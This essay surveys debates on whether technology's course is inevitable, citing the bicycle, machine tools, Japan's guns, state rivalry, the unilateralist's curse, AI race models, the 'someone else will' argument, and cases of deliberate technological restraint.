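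Wars offer a rough test of what happens when researchers stop hearing from one another. After 1914, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' papers grew less similar in subject every year until the fighting ended. War work may explain part of this change. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem that nobody he asked in the United States could solve, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but the positions of its branches and twigs are not. He thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody can see in advance, because few people are looking for them.

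### What isolated societies had in common

Barnett and his co-authors list many things that the Aztecs and the Spanish shared after more than 10,000 years of separation. Both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on rectangular grids, wove and dyed cotton, used money and the number zero, and had a monarch, nobles and tax officials.

Spain had not invented all of these things. Its zero came from India by way of the Arab world, and its gunpowder and paper came from China. So this is a single comparison, between the Americas and the whole connected Old World. Still, people in the Americas developed farming, cities, writing and metalworking without help from the Old World, which is good evidence that somebody will invent such things in a large, settled population.

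Independent invention is much weaker evidence that the timing and form of a technology are fixed. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than 2,000 years after it appeared in Mesopotamia. The Incas governed about ten million people without writing of the usual kind, and kept their accounts on knotted cords.

The wheel is an awkward example for the essay, which lists it among the things that separate civilisations developed. In *Technocalvinism*, the most detailed reply to the essay, Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and built long, straight roads but never made carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

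Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of technology, notes in *Technically Lost* that the Middle East had known the wheel for thousands of years but largely did without carts from about the fifth century to the nineteenth. The historian Richard Bulliet argues that this was because pack camels were cheaper. If he is right, people in the region chose the efficient method, as Barnett and his co-authors would expect, but it was not the one their neighbours used. Their essay allows for local differences in materials, such as clay tablets in one place and papyrus in another, but local conditions can also determine whether people use a technology at all.

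Maas also collects techniques that people lost and later reinvented. Inventors built submarines independently in 1776, 1797 and 1879, and armies in different parts of the world invented the crossbow, forgot it and invented it again. The Royal Navy made lemon juice standard issue against scurvy by 1799 but replaced it in 1860 with a substitute that did not work, and scientists did not rediscover the cure until the early twentieth century. These reinventions support the claim that somebody will invent such techniques, but sailors who developed scurvy in the intervening decades went without the cure.

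A determinist can reply that ancient and remote societies don't count, because they were not technological civilisations in the relevant sense. In *No True Scotland*, Maas examines five ways of drawing that line. The first is the popular image of a civilisation, with its pyramids, roads and armies. This makes the argument circular, because societies chosen for having certain technologies will of course have them. Lasting monuments are also a poor test, because wood doesn't survive as stone does. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers in what is now Pakistan that were taller than almost anything in Rome, but they burned down completely. Maas also rejects moral achievement as a test, because oppressive societies invented things too, and the ability to survive attack, because simpler societies sometimes outlasted empires.

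Maas recommends admitting all societies as cases and then judging how much we can learn from each. The alternative he takes most seriously is to count a society only if its technology led towards the Industrial Revolution. But historians disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution depended on coal, printing, population, a culture of improvement or a long period of peace, so they cannot agree on which societies were heading towards it.

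This is fair as a rule about evidence, but the determinist still has a good argument. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought that technical change became predictable only once capitalism gave firms everywhere the same reasons to cut costs. The Inca empire could manage without carts partly because it had no competitors that used them. Old cases of divergence show that a society can thrive on an unusual set of technologies, but they are much weaker evidence that a modern country could do so while trading with all the others.

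### The bicycle and the machine tool

The social constructivists' account of the bicycle comes mainly from a 1984 paper by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who wanted to show that inventors did not arrive at the modern bicycle simply by discovering the best design.

In the 1870s the usual bicycle had its pedals fixed to a huge front wheel. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so a bigger wheel made the bicycle faster. But the rider sat almost on top of the wheel and could easily pitch over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker asked what different groups made of this machine. Athletic young men enjoyed the danger, and the height let them show off. Women, who were expected to ride in long skirts, and older men found it unsafe. Pinch and Bijker concluded that these groups were in effect dealing with two different artefacts, since the bicycle worked very well for the young men and didn't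 work at all for the others.

Makers tried many ways to make cycling safer, including tricycles, machines with the small wheel in front, and, in 1879, a low bicycle with a chain driving the back wheel. John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888, at first to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the fat tyres until riders who used them began to win. Racers then saw the tyre as a way to go faster, and joined everyone else on low bicycles. Pinch and Bijker say the whole process took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898.

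The cycling historian Nick Clayton later complained that they had relied on poor secondary histories. A more general difficulty is that the mechanics explain much of the outcome. With a chain that turns the back wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a wheel 0.7 metres across travels the same 4.4 metres. Once makers could produce good chains, a high wheel no longer offered a speed advantage, and racers would probably have abandoned it even if no woman had ever wanted to ride. The study explains convincingly how people argued their way to the modern design and why it took so long, but it gives little reason to think they could have ended up with a very different one.

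David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) describes a clearer choice in the history of machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate these tools. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on magnetic tape. The machine then made copies by playing back the tape. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on tape as numbers, so the machinist no longer decided how to make the part.

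General Electric had a working record-playback system by 1947 but did not pursue it for long. Numerical control had a much richer backer in the US Air Force, which began paying for its development in 1949. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a machine in 1952. Few companies wanted to buy one, so the Air Force bought more than a hundred for its contractors. Noble argued that managers and engineers also liked numerical control because it moved decisions from the workshop to the office, where unions had less power. The machines often disappointed them because firms still needed skilled people standing by to deal with worn tools, varying castings and program errors.

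Noble's critics can point out that the Air Force had a technical reason for its preference. It needed aircraft parts with mathematically defined curves, and machinists could record only the curves they could cut by hand. But most workshops made simpler parts and could not afford the machines designed for the Air Force.

Cheap computers later made numerical control standard in every industrial country, which suggests that it would have arrived without the Air Force, though perhaps later. But the technology did not determine who wrote the programs. When Arndt Sorge and his colleagues compared British and West German factories around 1980, they found that the German firms left more of the programming to workers on the shop floor. The same technology could therefore be organised in different ways, with different effects on the people who used it. The Air Force and the managers had some control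 over the design of machine tools, but the machinists had almost none.

### Whether both sides can be right

The historian Thomas Misa noticed in 1988 that scholars' conclusions tend to depend on the scale of what they study. Those who study whole societies over centuries usually find that technology drives history, while those who study particular firms or inventions find people making choices. Dafoe drew on this observation to suggest that both groups may be right.

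Whether invention looks fixed or chosen may depend partly on the scale at which historians study it. A book that covers five centuries has no room for committee meetings, so the decisions made in them seem not to have mattered, whereas a book about one committee is mostly about those decisions. Misa recommended studying the level in between, such as industries and professional associations, where historians can see both the decisions and what limited them.

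Small events can be open while large trends are fixed. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, but 10,000 tosses will produce between 4,900 and 5,100 heads about 95 per cent of the time. The total is predictable because the tosses are independent and their effects cancel out. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the effects build up instead, and a few early choices determine what everybody uses. Whether small choices add up to a predictable trend therefore depends on how they affect one another. An early design mistake disappears if riders can easily switch to a faster bicycle, but it may last for ever if everyone must use the same standard.

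Better evidence would come from measuring trends across many societies, as Peter Turchin and his colleagues did for military technology before the industrial age (quoted in Isegoria, *All of these factors are strong predictors of change in military technology*, 2025). World population size, the connections between regions, and a few basic advances such as ironworking and horse riding were strong predictors of change. The size of an individual state and the sophistication of its government mattered little. This is evidence of a large-scale trend that no single ruler set, although we would expect rivals to copy each other fastest in war.

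Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, divides the question in a similar way. He thinks people can greatly influence the timing, order and details of technologies, but expects the major ones to appear eventually in some form. The evidence from multiples and from the Americas fits this well. Determinists are therefore mostly right that somebody will invent the important things, and constructivists are mostly right about form and use. Timing lies in between, since a discovery that many people are looking for is unlikely to take long, while one that nobody is looking for may take centuries.

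### What follows for those who want to steer

Drago named his reply after the Protestant reformer John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. He thinks Barnett and his co-authors appeal to inevitability in a similar way, to free themselves of blame for what they build. He also accuses them of changing their claim. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once conditions are right. Later they limit this to technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages, and say that people can restrain the others if good substitutes exist.

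This leads to his best objection, that nothing could count against the theory. If people develop a technology, it must have had a decisive advantage, and if they don't, either it had none or not enough time has passed. The essay treats human cloning this way, as something that would take decades or centuries to bring any advantage. To make the theory testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which technologies have such an advantage and how long people can resist them.

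Drago is less persuasive when he argues that people who really believed in inevitability would not bother to recruit engineers. Barnett and his co-authors say that the destination is fixed but that people can reach it sooner, and they want to do so because they expect great benefits. Their position is consistent, but it means that people have some control over timing, and timing can have permanent effects. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years while coal was cheaper. Cheap solar panels would perhaps have come anyway, but every decade of delay would have left more carbon dioxide in the air.

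The essay also started an argument online about how much individuals matter. One critic cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported it as real, a nuclear war might have ended most technological development. The example shows how much one decision can matter, but it is consistent with Bostrom's conjecture, which assumes that development continues. Another writer accepted that automation is inevitable but argued that the distribution of its benefits is not, because that depends on who owns the machines.

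Believing that invention follows a fixed course can affect what happens. Technology and Society quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who thought it "has real consequences" when influential people believe that technology drives history. An engineer who expects a machine to be built whether or not she helps has one less reason to refuse to build it.

Even a convinced determinist can care how an outcome comes about. Keller, who calls himself one in *Water Above the Ocean*, compares the coming of automation to the end of the British Empire. He thinks the colonies were bound to become independent, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. He adds that water does not always reach the valley floor, since some of it has stayed frozen in glaciers for a million years. Barnett and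 his co-authors would answer that if anyone holds back, others will go ahead. But that argument is about competition, and it would apply even if inventions could come in any order.

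## How competition takes choices away

A government that dislikes a weapon may build it anyway because it expects a rival to do so. A firm that would rather keep its skilled workers may replace them with machines because other firms are cutting their prices. Ellul's argument lacked a reason why people would keep adopting the most efficient method, and this kind of competition might supply one.

### Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism

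Dafoe developed this idea into a theory, military-economic adaptationism, in *On Technological Determinism* (*Science, Technology & Human Values*, 2015). The theory holds that military and economic competition selects powerful technologies regardless of what people want. It depends on three conditions. Societies must differ in their technologies and in the institutions that go with them. Some of these differences must make a society richer or stronger in war. Competition must also be intense enough to spread the arrangements that give these advantages, through conquest, faster growth or imitation.

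Farming may have spread this way. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. But farmland feeds far more people than the same area of forest, and large groups could push small ones off good land. Farming could therefore replace foraging even if hardly anyone preferred the farmer's life.

If the theory is right, people can understand their situation perfectly and still be unable to change it. A king who knows that a standing army will ruin his peasants may have to raise one if his neighbour has. Competition constrains only the choices that affect power, so a country that fears invasion has little choice about artillery but still has a great deal of choice about bicycles. Dafoe treats his theory as one case of a wider theory, in which selection can also come from other forces, such as the tastes of social groups.

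Selection can work with few defeats because leaders can see what happened to a country that fell behind and change course before the same happens to theirs. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. From inside the country, the change looks like an ordinary political decision, with debates and votes. Vicarious selection also makes the theory harder to test, since leaders may copy a foreign technology because they admire it or wrongly believe they need it to survive.

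Dafoe limits the theory by treating competition between firms as open to social control, since a legislature can change what firms are allowed to compete over. When Parliament limited the working day, British mills kept competing, but no longer by extending hours past the legal limit. States have no legislature above them. Treaties can sometimes bind them in a similar way, but nobody can reliably force a great power to comply.

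### Japan's guns and Britain's electricity

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and massed gunners helped Oda Nobunaga win the battle of Nagashino in 1575. After the Tokugawa family unified the country, it brought gunmaking under central control. From 1607 gunsmiths needed official permission to fill orders, and few orders came. For more than two centuries Japan hardly improved its firearms, while European armies went from matchlocks to flintlocks and then to rifles.

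In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The government had no navy that could stop him, and it signed a treaty the next year. Japanese leaders also knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War a decade earlier. They bought modern rifles and ships, and after the revolution of 1868 the Meiji state introduced conscription and built factories and railways. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Japan is a good example of vicarious selection because it rearmed in response to the threat of conquest, before anyone had conquered it.

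After winning a civil war, Japan's government disarmed its rivals, as a victor would be expected to do, and then faced no serious enemy at home or abroad. Farmers kept many guns to scare animals away from their crops, and feudal lords kept stocks of them. The usual account, that the samurai gave up the gun because they preferred the sword, is therefore too simple. The history still supports Dafoe, because Japan had control over its military technology while competition was weak and lost much of that control when competition returned.

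His second case comes from Hughes's history of electricity networks. Before the First World War, London alone had about 65 electricity suppliers, which used ten frequencies. Engineers knew from Berlin and Chicago that large, connected systems would have been cheaper to run, but British local authorities guarded their independence and Parliament protected it. During the war, munitions factories needed far more power, so the government controlled the building of new plant and pressed neighbouring suppliers to link their systems. After the war, Parliament removed the compulsion from a bill that would have forced suppliers to combine, and passed it in 1919. It did not create a board to build a national grid until 1926.

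So the local authorities could resist a more efficient system in peacetime but much less easily in war, as the theory predicts. Later history fits the theory less well, because Britain built its grid in peacetime, although fear of foreign industrial competition was one of the reasons. The case also shows that competition can shift control rather than destroy it, since the suppliers lost some of their freedom to choose while the national government gained a say over electricity that it had never had.

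### International rivalry and the spread of machines

Two cases are too few to test the theory well. In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Milner and Solstad offer a larger test by asking why many countries adopt many new technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They argue that established industries hurt by new technology lobby governments to block it, and that governments resist this lobbying when they fear other states.

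They express the idea in a formal model in which a government chooses a level of support for a new technology, *s*. Firms that would lose from the technology offer the government money or votes to keep *s* low, and consumers who would gain offer the same to raise it. More technology also makes the country stronger in a dispute with another state. In equilibrium the government picks the *s* that makes this sum as large as possible:

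3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

V is the expected result of a possible dispute, and τ measures how competitive the international system is. The terms g_f and g_c are what the technology itself is worth to firms and to consumers. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers would all suffer from a defeat. As τ rises, even the firms have less reason to oppose the technology.

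Competition between states is hard to measure directly, so the study uses the concentration of power. Each state has a share π of the world's military spending, soldiers, population, city population, iron and steel production, and energy use. For *n* states, concentration is

√[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The measure of concentration is 0 if four states have equal shares of power, and 0.6 if one has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each. Milner and Solstad expect more rivalry when power is less concentrated, and they find that wars and military disputes are more common and military spending is higher at those times.

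The study covered twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Its main analysis has 82,567 observations, each measuring one year's growth in a country's use of one technology per person. When concentration was at its average of 0.28, use grew by 4.26 per cent a year. When it was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24, expected growth was 5.6 per cent a year, about 31 per cent faster. This difference was larger than those the study found for civil war, war between states or a shift towards democracy. The relationship was about 20 per cent stronger when the analysis excluded televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict.

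Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way around. This makes it less likely that technology caused the rivalry, although a third factor could still have influenced both.

The number of observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Concentration has one value per year for the whole world, so the study has fewer than 200 values of its explanatory variable, and those of neighbouring years are similar. When Milner and Solstad repeated the analysis with one observation per year, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the pace of adoption. But long trends that move together for unrelated reasons can also produce such figures. The measure of power includes steel and energy, which themselves depend on technology, though leaving them out did not change the result.

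Sweden's railways show how the process could work. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament rejected proposals to pay for railways, and private schemes failed too. Opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, just before a new session of parliament. Supporters now compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments. People had known for years that trains could carry troops, so what had changed was the sense of danger. By the early 1870s railway building took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

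The result partly supports Dafoe's theory. It concerns how fast countries adopt existing technologies, but Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and when the twenty technologies were invented. The result also means that governments can block a technology for decades when they feel safe, which is much more control than Ellul thought they had.

### Why everyone develops what nobody wants

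A small example shows how competition can defeat people who agree about what would be best. Suppose three developers can each build a new technology. Building it earns the developer 4, but every time anyone builds it, all three lose 3, perhaps through pollution or greater danger. The payoffs to one developer depend on what the other two do:

| Others who develop | Payoff from developing | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from developing, with a penalty of 2 |
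|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | −5 | −6 | −7 |

Developing always leaves a developer 1 better off than holding back, because the developer gains 4 and bears only 3 of the resulting harm. So all three develop and each ends at −5, whereas each would have ended at 0 if all three had held back. None of them is ignorant or malicious, and promising to hold back doesn't help, since each would gain 1 by breaking the promise. The three control the outcome in principle but not in practice.

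Suppose an authority imposes a fine of 2 on anyone who develops the technology. Each developer is then better off by 1 if it holds back, whatever the others do, so nobody develops it and nobody is fined. Any fine above 1 would be enough. But the fine prevents all development only if it applies to everyone. If the authority can't reach one of the three, that developer develops the technology and gets 1, while the other two get −3. This is still better for them than the −5 they would get if all three developed it, so a rule that covers only some countries or firms can be worth having, even for those it binds.

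The example leaves out the danger of falling behind, which is central to Dafoe's theory. Suppose a developer who holds back loses another 2 if anyone else goes ahead, because a stronger rival can now take its customers or territory. With the fine of 2 in place, holding back is still better when nobody else develops (0 versus −1). But if one other developer goes ahead, holding back yields −5 and developing yields −4. There are now two stable outcomes, because all three developers hold back if they expect restraint and race if they expect a race. A fine that was large enough for polluters is therefore too small for rivals who distrust one another, unless something also changes what they expect. Raising it above 3 would make holding back the better choice whatever the others do.

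### The unilateralist's curse

A group can end up with something most of its members reject even when they are not rivals. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. Their example is a future in which any of the twenty most technically advanced countries could cool the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one decides that the benefits outweigh them and goes ahead, which cools the whole planet.

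If each of N actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful project to be worthwhile, and they judge independently, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If twenty actors decide independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly going ahead with a project, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With five actors it is about 23 per cent, and with one it is 5 per cent. With twenty, the project would probably go ahead even if all of them were careful and well informed. If they decided by majority vote instead, at least eleven would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

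In real cases, it is often hard to say whether the person who acted was wrong. One of the clearest cases is from Australia, where many settlers could have released European rabbits. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

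Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. One way is to estimate the project's value assuming everyone else has judged it harmful, since that is the only case in which acting alone makes a difference. In one version of their model, a sole actor should go ahead if the estimated value is above 0, but each of four actors should go ahead only if their own estimate is above 1, which is as large as the typical error. A simpler way is to let one person decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action. Bostrom and colleagues prefer that people defer to existing laws and customs where these would also remove the bias.

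*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, argues that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The formula also applies to good projects. If each of twenty actors has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing that a project is good, and any of them can act alone, it has a 64 per cent chance of going ahead, but a majority vote would almost certainly stop it. Many useful inventions began as ideas that nearly everyone dismissed. So the argument for restraint is strongest when one actor's mistake would affect everybody and nobody could undo it, as with the rabbits. It is weaker when the actors rely on the same evidence, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes, and twenty actors may be little more likely than one to go ahead wrongly.

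### A race in which carelessness helps

Competition can also affect how carefully people develop a technology. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this effect in *Racing to the precipice*. They had artificial intelligence in mind, but say the model also applies to other technological races in which finishing first is a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams race to build a powerful machine. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's machine works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is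 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, so that

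se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, while a larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more to the result than skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

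| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this example because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Ignorance is always the safest condition in the model. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and how much skill matters.

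But secrecy would not necessarily make a real race safer. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy makes public debate about the dangers harder. That paper still relies on the race model's main lesson, that those who abandon safety may finish first. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, with several of the projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

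The model makes the strong assumptions that only the winner matters, that precautions never help a team to finish, and that no regulator or customer punishes carelessness. In aviation, by contrast, a manufacturer whose aircraft crash loses orders. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence about how people behave when the assumptions do hold. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a game against an opponent. Their attitude to risk did not fully explain their choices. They responded to the opponent's earlier moves, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is very different from a company or an army, but the result supports the claim that rivalry can make people less careful.

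### "If I do not, someone else will"

People who work on technologies they think harmful often defend themselves by saying that somebody else would do the work if they refused. Politicians use the same defence for selling weapons. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, reports that Prince Charles allegedly used it after he appeared at an arms fair in Dubai, and that the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond later argued along similar lines. The full argument has four premises:

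1. If I refuse, someone else will do it.
2. The result will then be as bad as if I had done it.
3. My refusal will have no other good effects worth counting.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse.

It follows from these premises that doing the work is not wrong.

People often assume that a replacement exists without checking. In 2019 the Trump administration opposed a vote by American lawmakers to stop sending weapons to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, arguing that the two countries would simply buy them elsewhere. Defense One's *'If We Don't Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will' Is a Myth* (2023) disputes that countries cut off from American weapons will quickly find another source. An air force that flies American aircraft needs American spare parts, and its pilots and mechanics are trained on those aircraft, so changing supplier can take many years. Replacing a supplier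 of ordinary rifles is much easier.

Several people may be about to make the same discovery even though few of them could, or would, build the expensive technology it makes possible. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, according to Bostrom and colleagues, triggered the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he realised that he had overestimated the German threat.

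Refusing to develop a harmful technology can reduce the harm even when someone else is certain to develop it, because the refusal may delay it. Suppose a pesticide will injure 1,000 people a year until a safer one replaces it twelve years from now. If a chemist's refusal delays the pesticide by two years, 2,000 people escape injury. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar point about dangerous technologies that people are still learning to handle. In its model, development is safe only while the level of capability a developer can manage safely stays above the level it has reached. A race gives researchers less time at each level, so they are likely to have made less progress on safety when they reach the next. A delay would help much less if nobody used the extra time.

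Some people argue that taking part improves the result because their replacement would be worse, and they can be right. A careful engineer who takes the only post in a laboratory keeps a careless one out of it. But a careful company that enters a race usually adds a competitor without removing one. In the race model with μ = 2 and *e* = 1, where no team knows anyone's capability, adding a third team raises the probability of disaster from 0 to 33 per cent. All the teams in that model are equally willing to cut corners, so we can't conclude from this figure that a more careful newcomer would do harm. The newcomer still has to show that its good influence outweighs the extra pressure it puts on everyone else.

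The best-known discussion of a refusal's other effects is a 1975 essay by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, translated into Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. He gives the example of a scientist who is offered work on chemical weapons and knows that another candidate would take it. Glover judges acts largely by their consequences, so he can't simply answer that such work is always wrong, and he asks what else would follow from a refusal. The scientist could look for more useful research, whereas the other candidate, if turned down, would probably not choose a job for its usefulness. Refusing on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.

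Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job in order to do it slowly. That would require constant lying, and he doubts that people can keep such dishonesty out of the rest of their lives. Other effects come from what he calls spirals, in which the number of people who do something influences how many others do it. When people stop buying a currency, for example, confidence falls and still fewer buy it. Refusals could spread in a similar way, although it is very hard to predict when a spiral will start.

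Glover imagines 100 bandits who each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls. No bandit takes enough from anyone to notice, but all the villagers lose their lunch. He concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. This is a reply to people who say their contribution is too small to matter, such as one driver among millions, but not to the weapons scientist, whose refusal would leave the total harm unchanged if a replacement did exactly the same work. Glover accepts that the other effects may not give every scientist a good reason to refuse either, for example one who is little known and has a large family and no other prospects.

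Moral philosophers disagree about the remaining premise, that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse. Glover discusses what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world but not through him. He objects that people who follow it may avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer as a result. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that what a person does matters as well as what happens, and that someone who ignores this loses part of their integrity. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen tries to answer the argument while still judging acts by their consequences. He argues that an arms sale can also harm a regime's victims through what it expresses. If one seller replaces another, the weapons do the same damage, but these expressive harms add up with each seller. This seems right, though most victims would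 surely care more about the weapons.

None of these moral answers gives the person who refuses any more control. A scientist who refuses to work on a weapon may still see the laboratory finish it on time. The premise that someone else will do the work is different, because the people who believe it are often one another's replacements. Three chemists may each accept a job only because each expects the other two to accept it. Each is then right about the others, but only because all three hold the same belief.

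How much it would help to change developers' beliefs about each other depends on the incentives. In the original example with three developers, each gains 1 more by developing than by holding back, whatever the others do, so trust would change nothing without a penalty or some other change in the payoffs. With a fine of 2 and an extra loss for falling behind, each developer would hold back if it were sure the others would too. In that situation, a government makes a race more likely by announcing that one is inevitable, and rivals may be able to avoid a race if they can inspect each other's laboratories.

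## Technologies that were delayed, limited or given up

Governments and firms have sometimes turned down technologies that promised an advantage, so competition does not always decide whether a technology is adopted. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, declined to develop it, or abandoned it after developing it. He calls the list preliminary and says that many cases need much more study. He also rated each one, by his own judgement, for how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons would transfer to advanced AI.

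### What Maas counted

Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay for legal scholars, describes a collection of technologies that were delayed, limited or given up. Some were delayed for reasons other than caution. People wove cloth for about 5,000 years before the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Infighting among officials slowed India's nuclear weapons programme and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles. Other projects were stopped deliberately. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early network similar to the internet, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War.

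Only some of these cases are restraint, if restraint means deciding to delay, limit or give up a technology that one could pursue. The flying shuttle doesn't count, because nobody decided against it. Sawmills are an odder case. People believed there was a law against them, and this belief worked about as well as a real law, but it wasn't restraint by Parliament, which never passed a ban.

Maas thinks that historians and the public undercount restraint. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed to stop them, but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. People who learn of such a plan tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that its backers would have rushed to finish it if they had seen a chance.

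He is surely right that unbuilt machines leave fewer traces. But the forgotten proposals must include many bad ideas, probably a larger share than the remembered ones do, so finding more of them would not necessarily make restraint look more common. His list, like Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiple discoveries, also can't show how often restraint happens, because nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people did build.

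Early electric cars show how easily one can mistake a technical failure for a choice. American factories made 1,575 electric cars in 1900 and only 936 with petrol engines. Maas attributes the later decline of the electric car to taste, since buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that batteries were a much more likely reason, noting that their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. A comparison with petrol supports him. A kilogram of petrol contains roughly 12,000 watt-hours, while a kilogram of lead battery at the time stored perhaps 25. Even if the engine wasted four-fifths of its fuel, petrol delivered nearly a hundred times as much useful energy for its weight.

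Taste and engineering are hard to separate here, because people thought of electric cars as women's cars partly because they made short trips and needed no hand crank. Still, a car that could not reach the next town and back was at a disadvantage whatever buyers' tastes were. It seems best to leave electric cars off the list, and to ask whether the people who stopped work on the other technologies believed at the time that the technology would work and that they could afford it. Maas accepts that some projects ended because their backers thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He finds real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion in only "a few cases".

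### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group, uses a narrower definition that avoids some of these problems. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what was at stake:

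| Technology | Value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering to limit global warming | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 |

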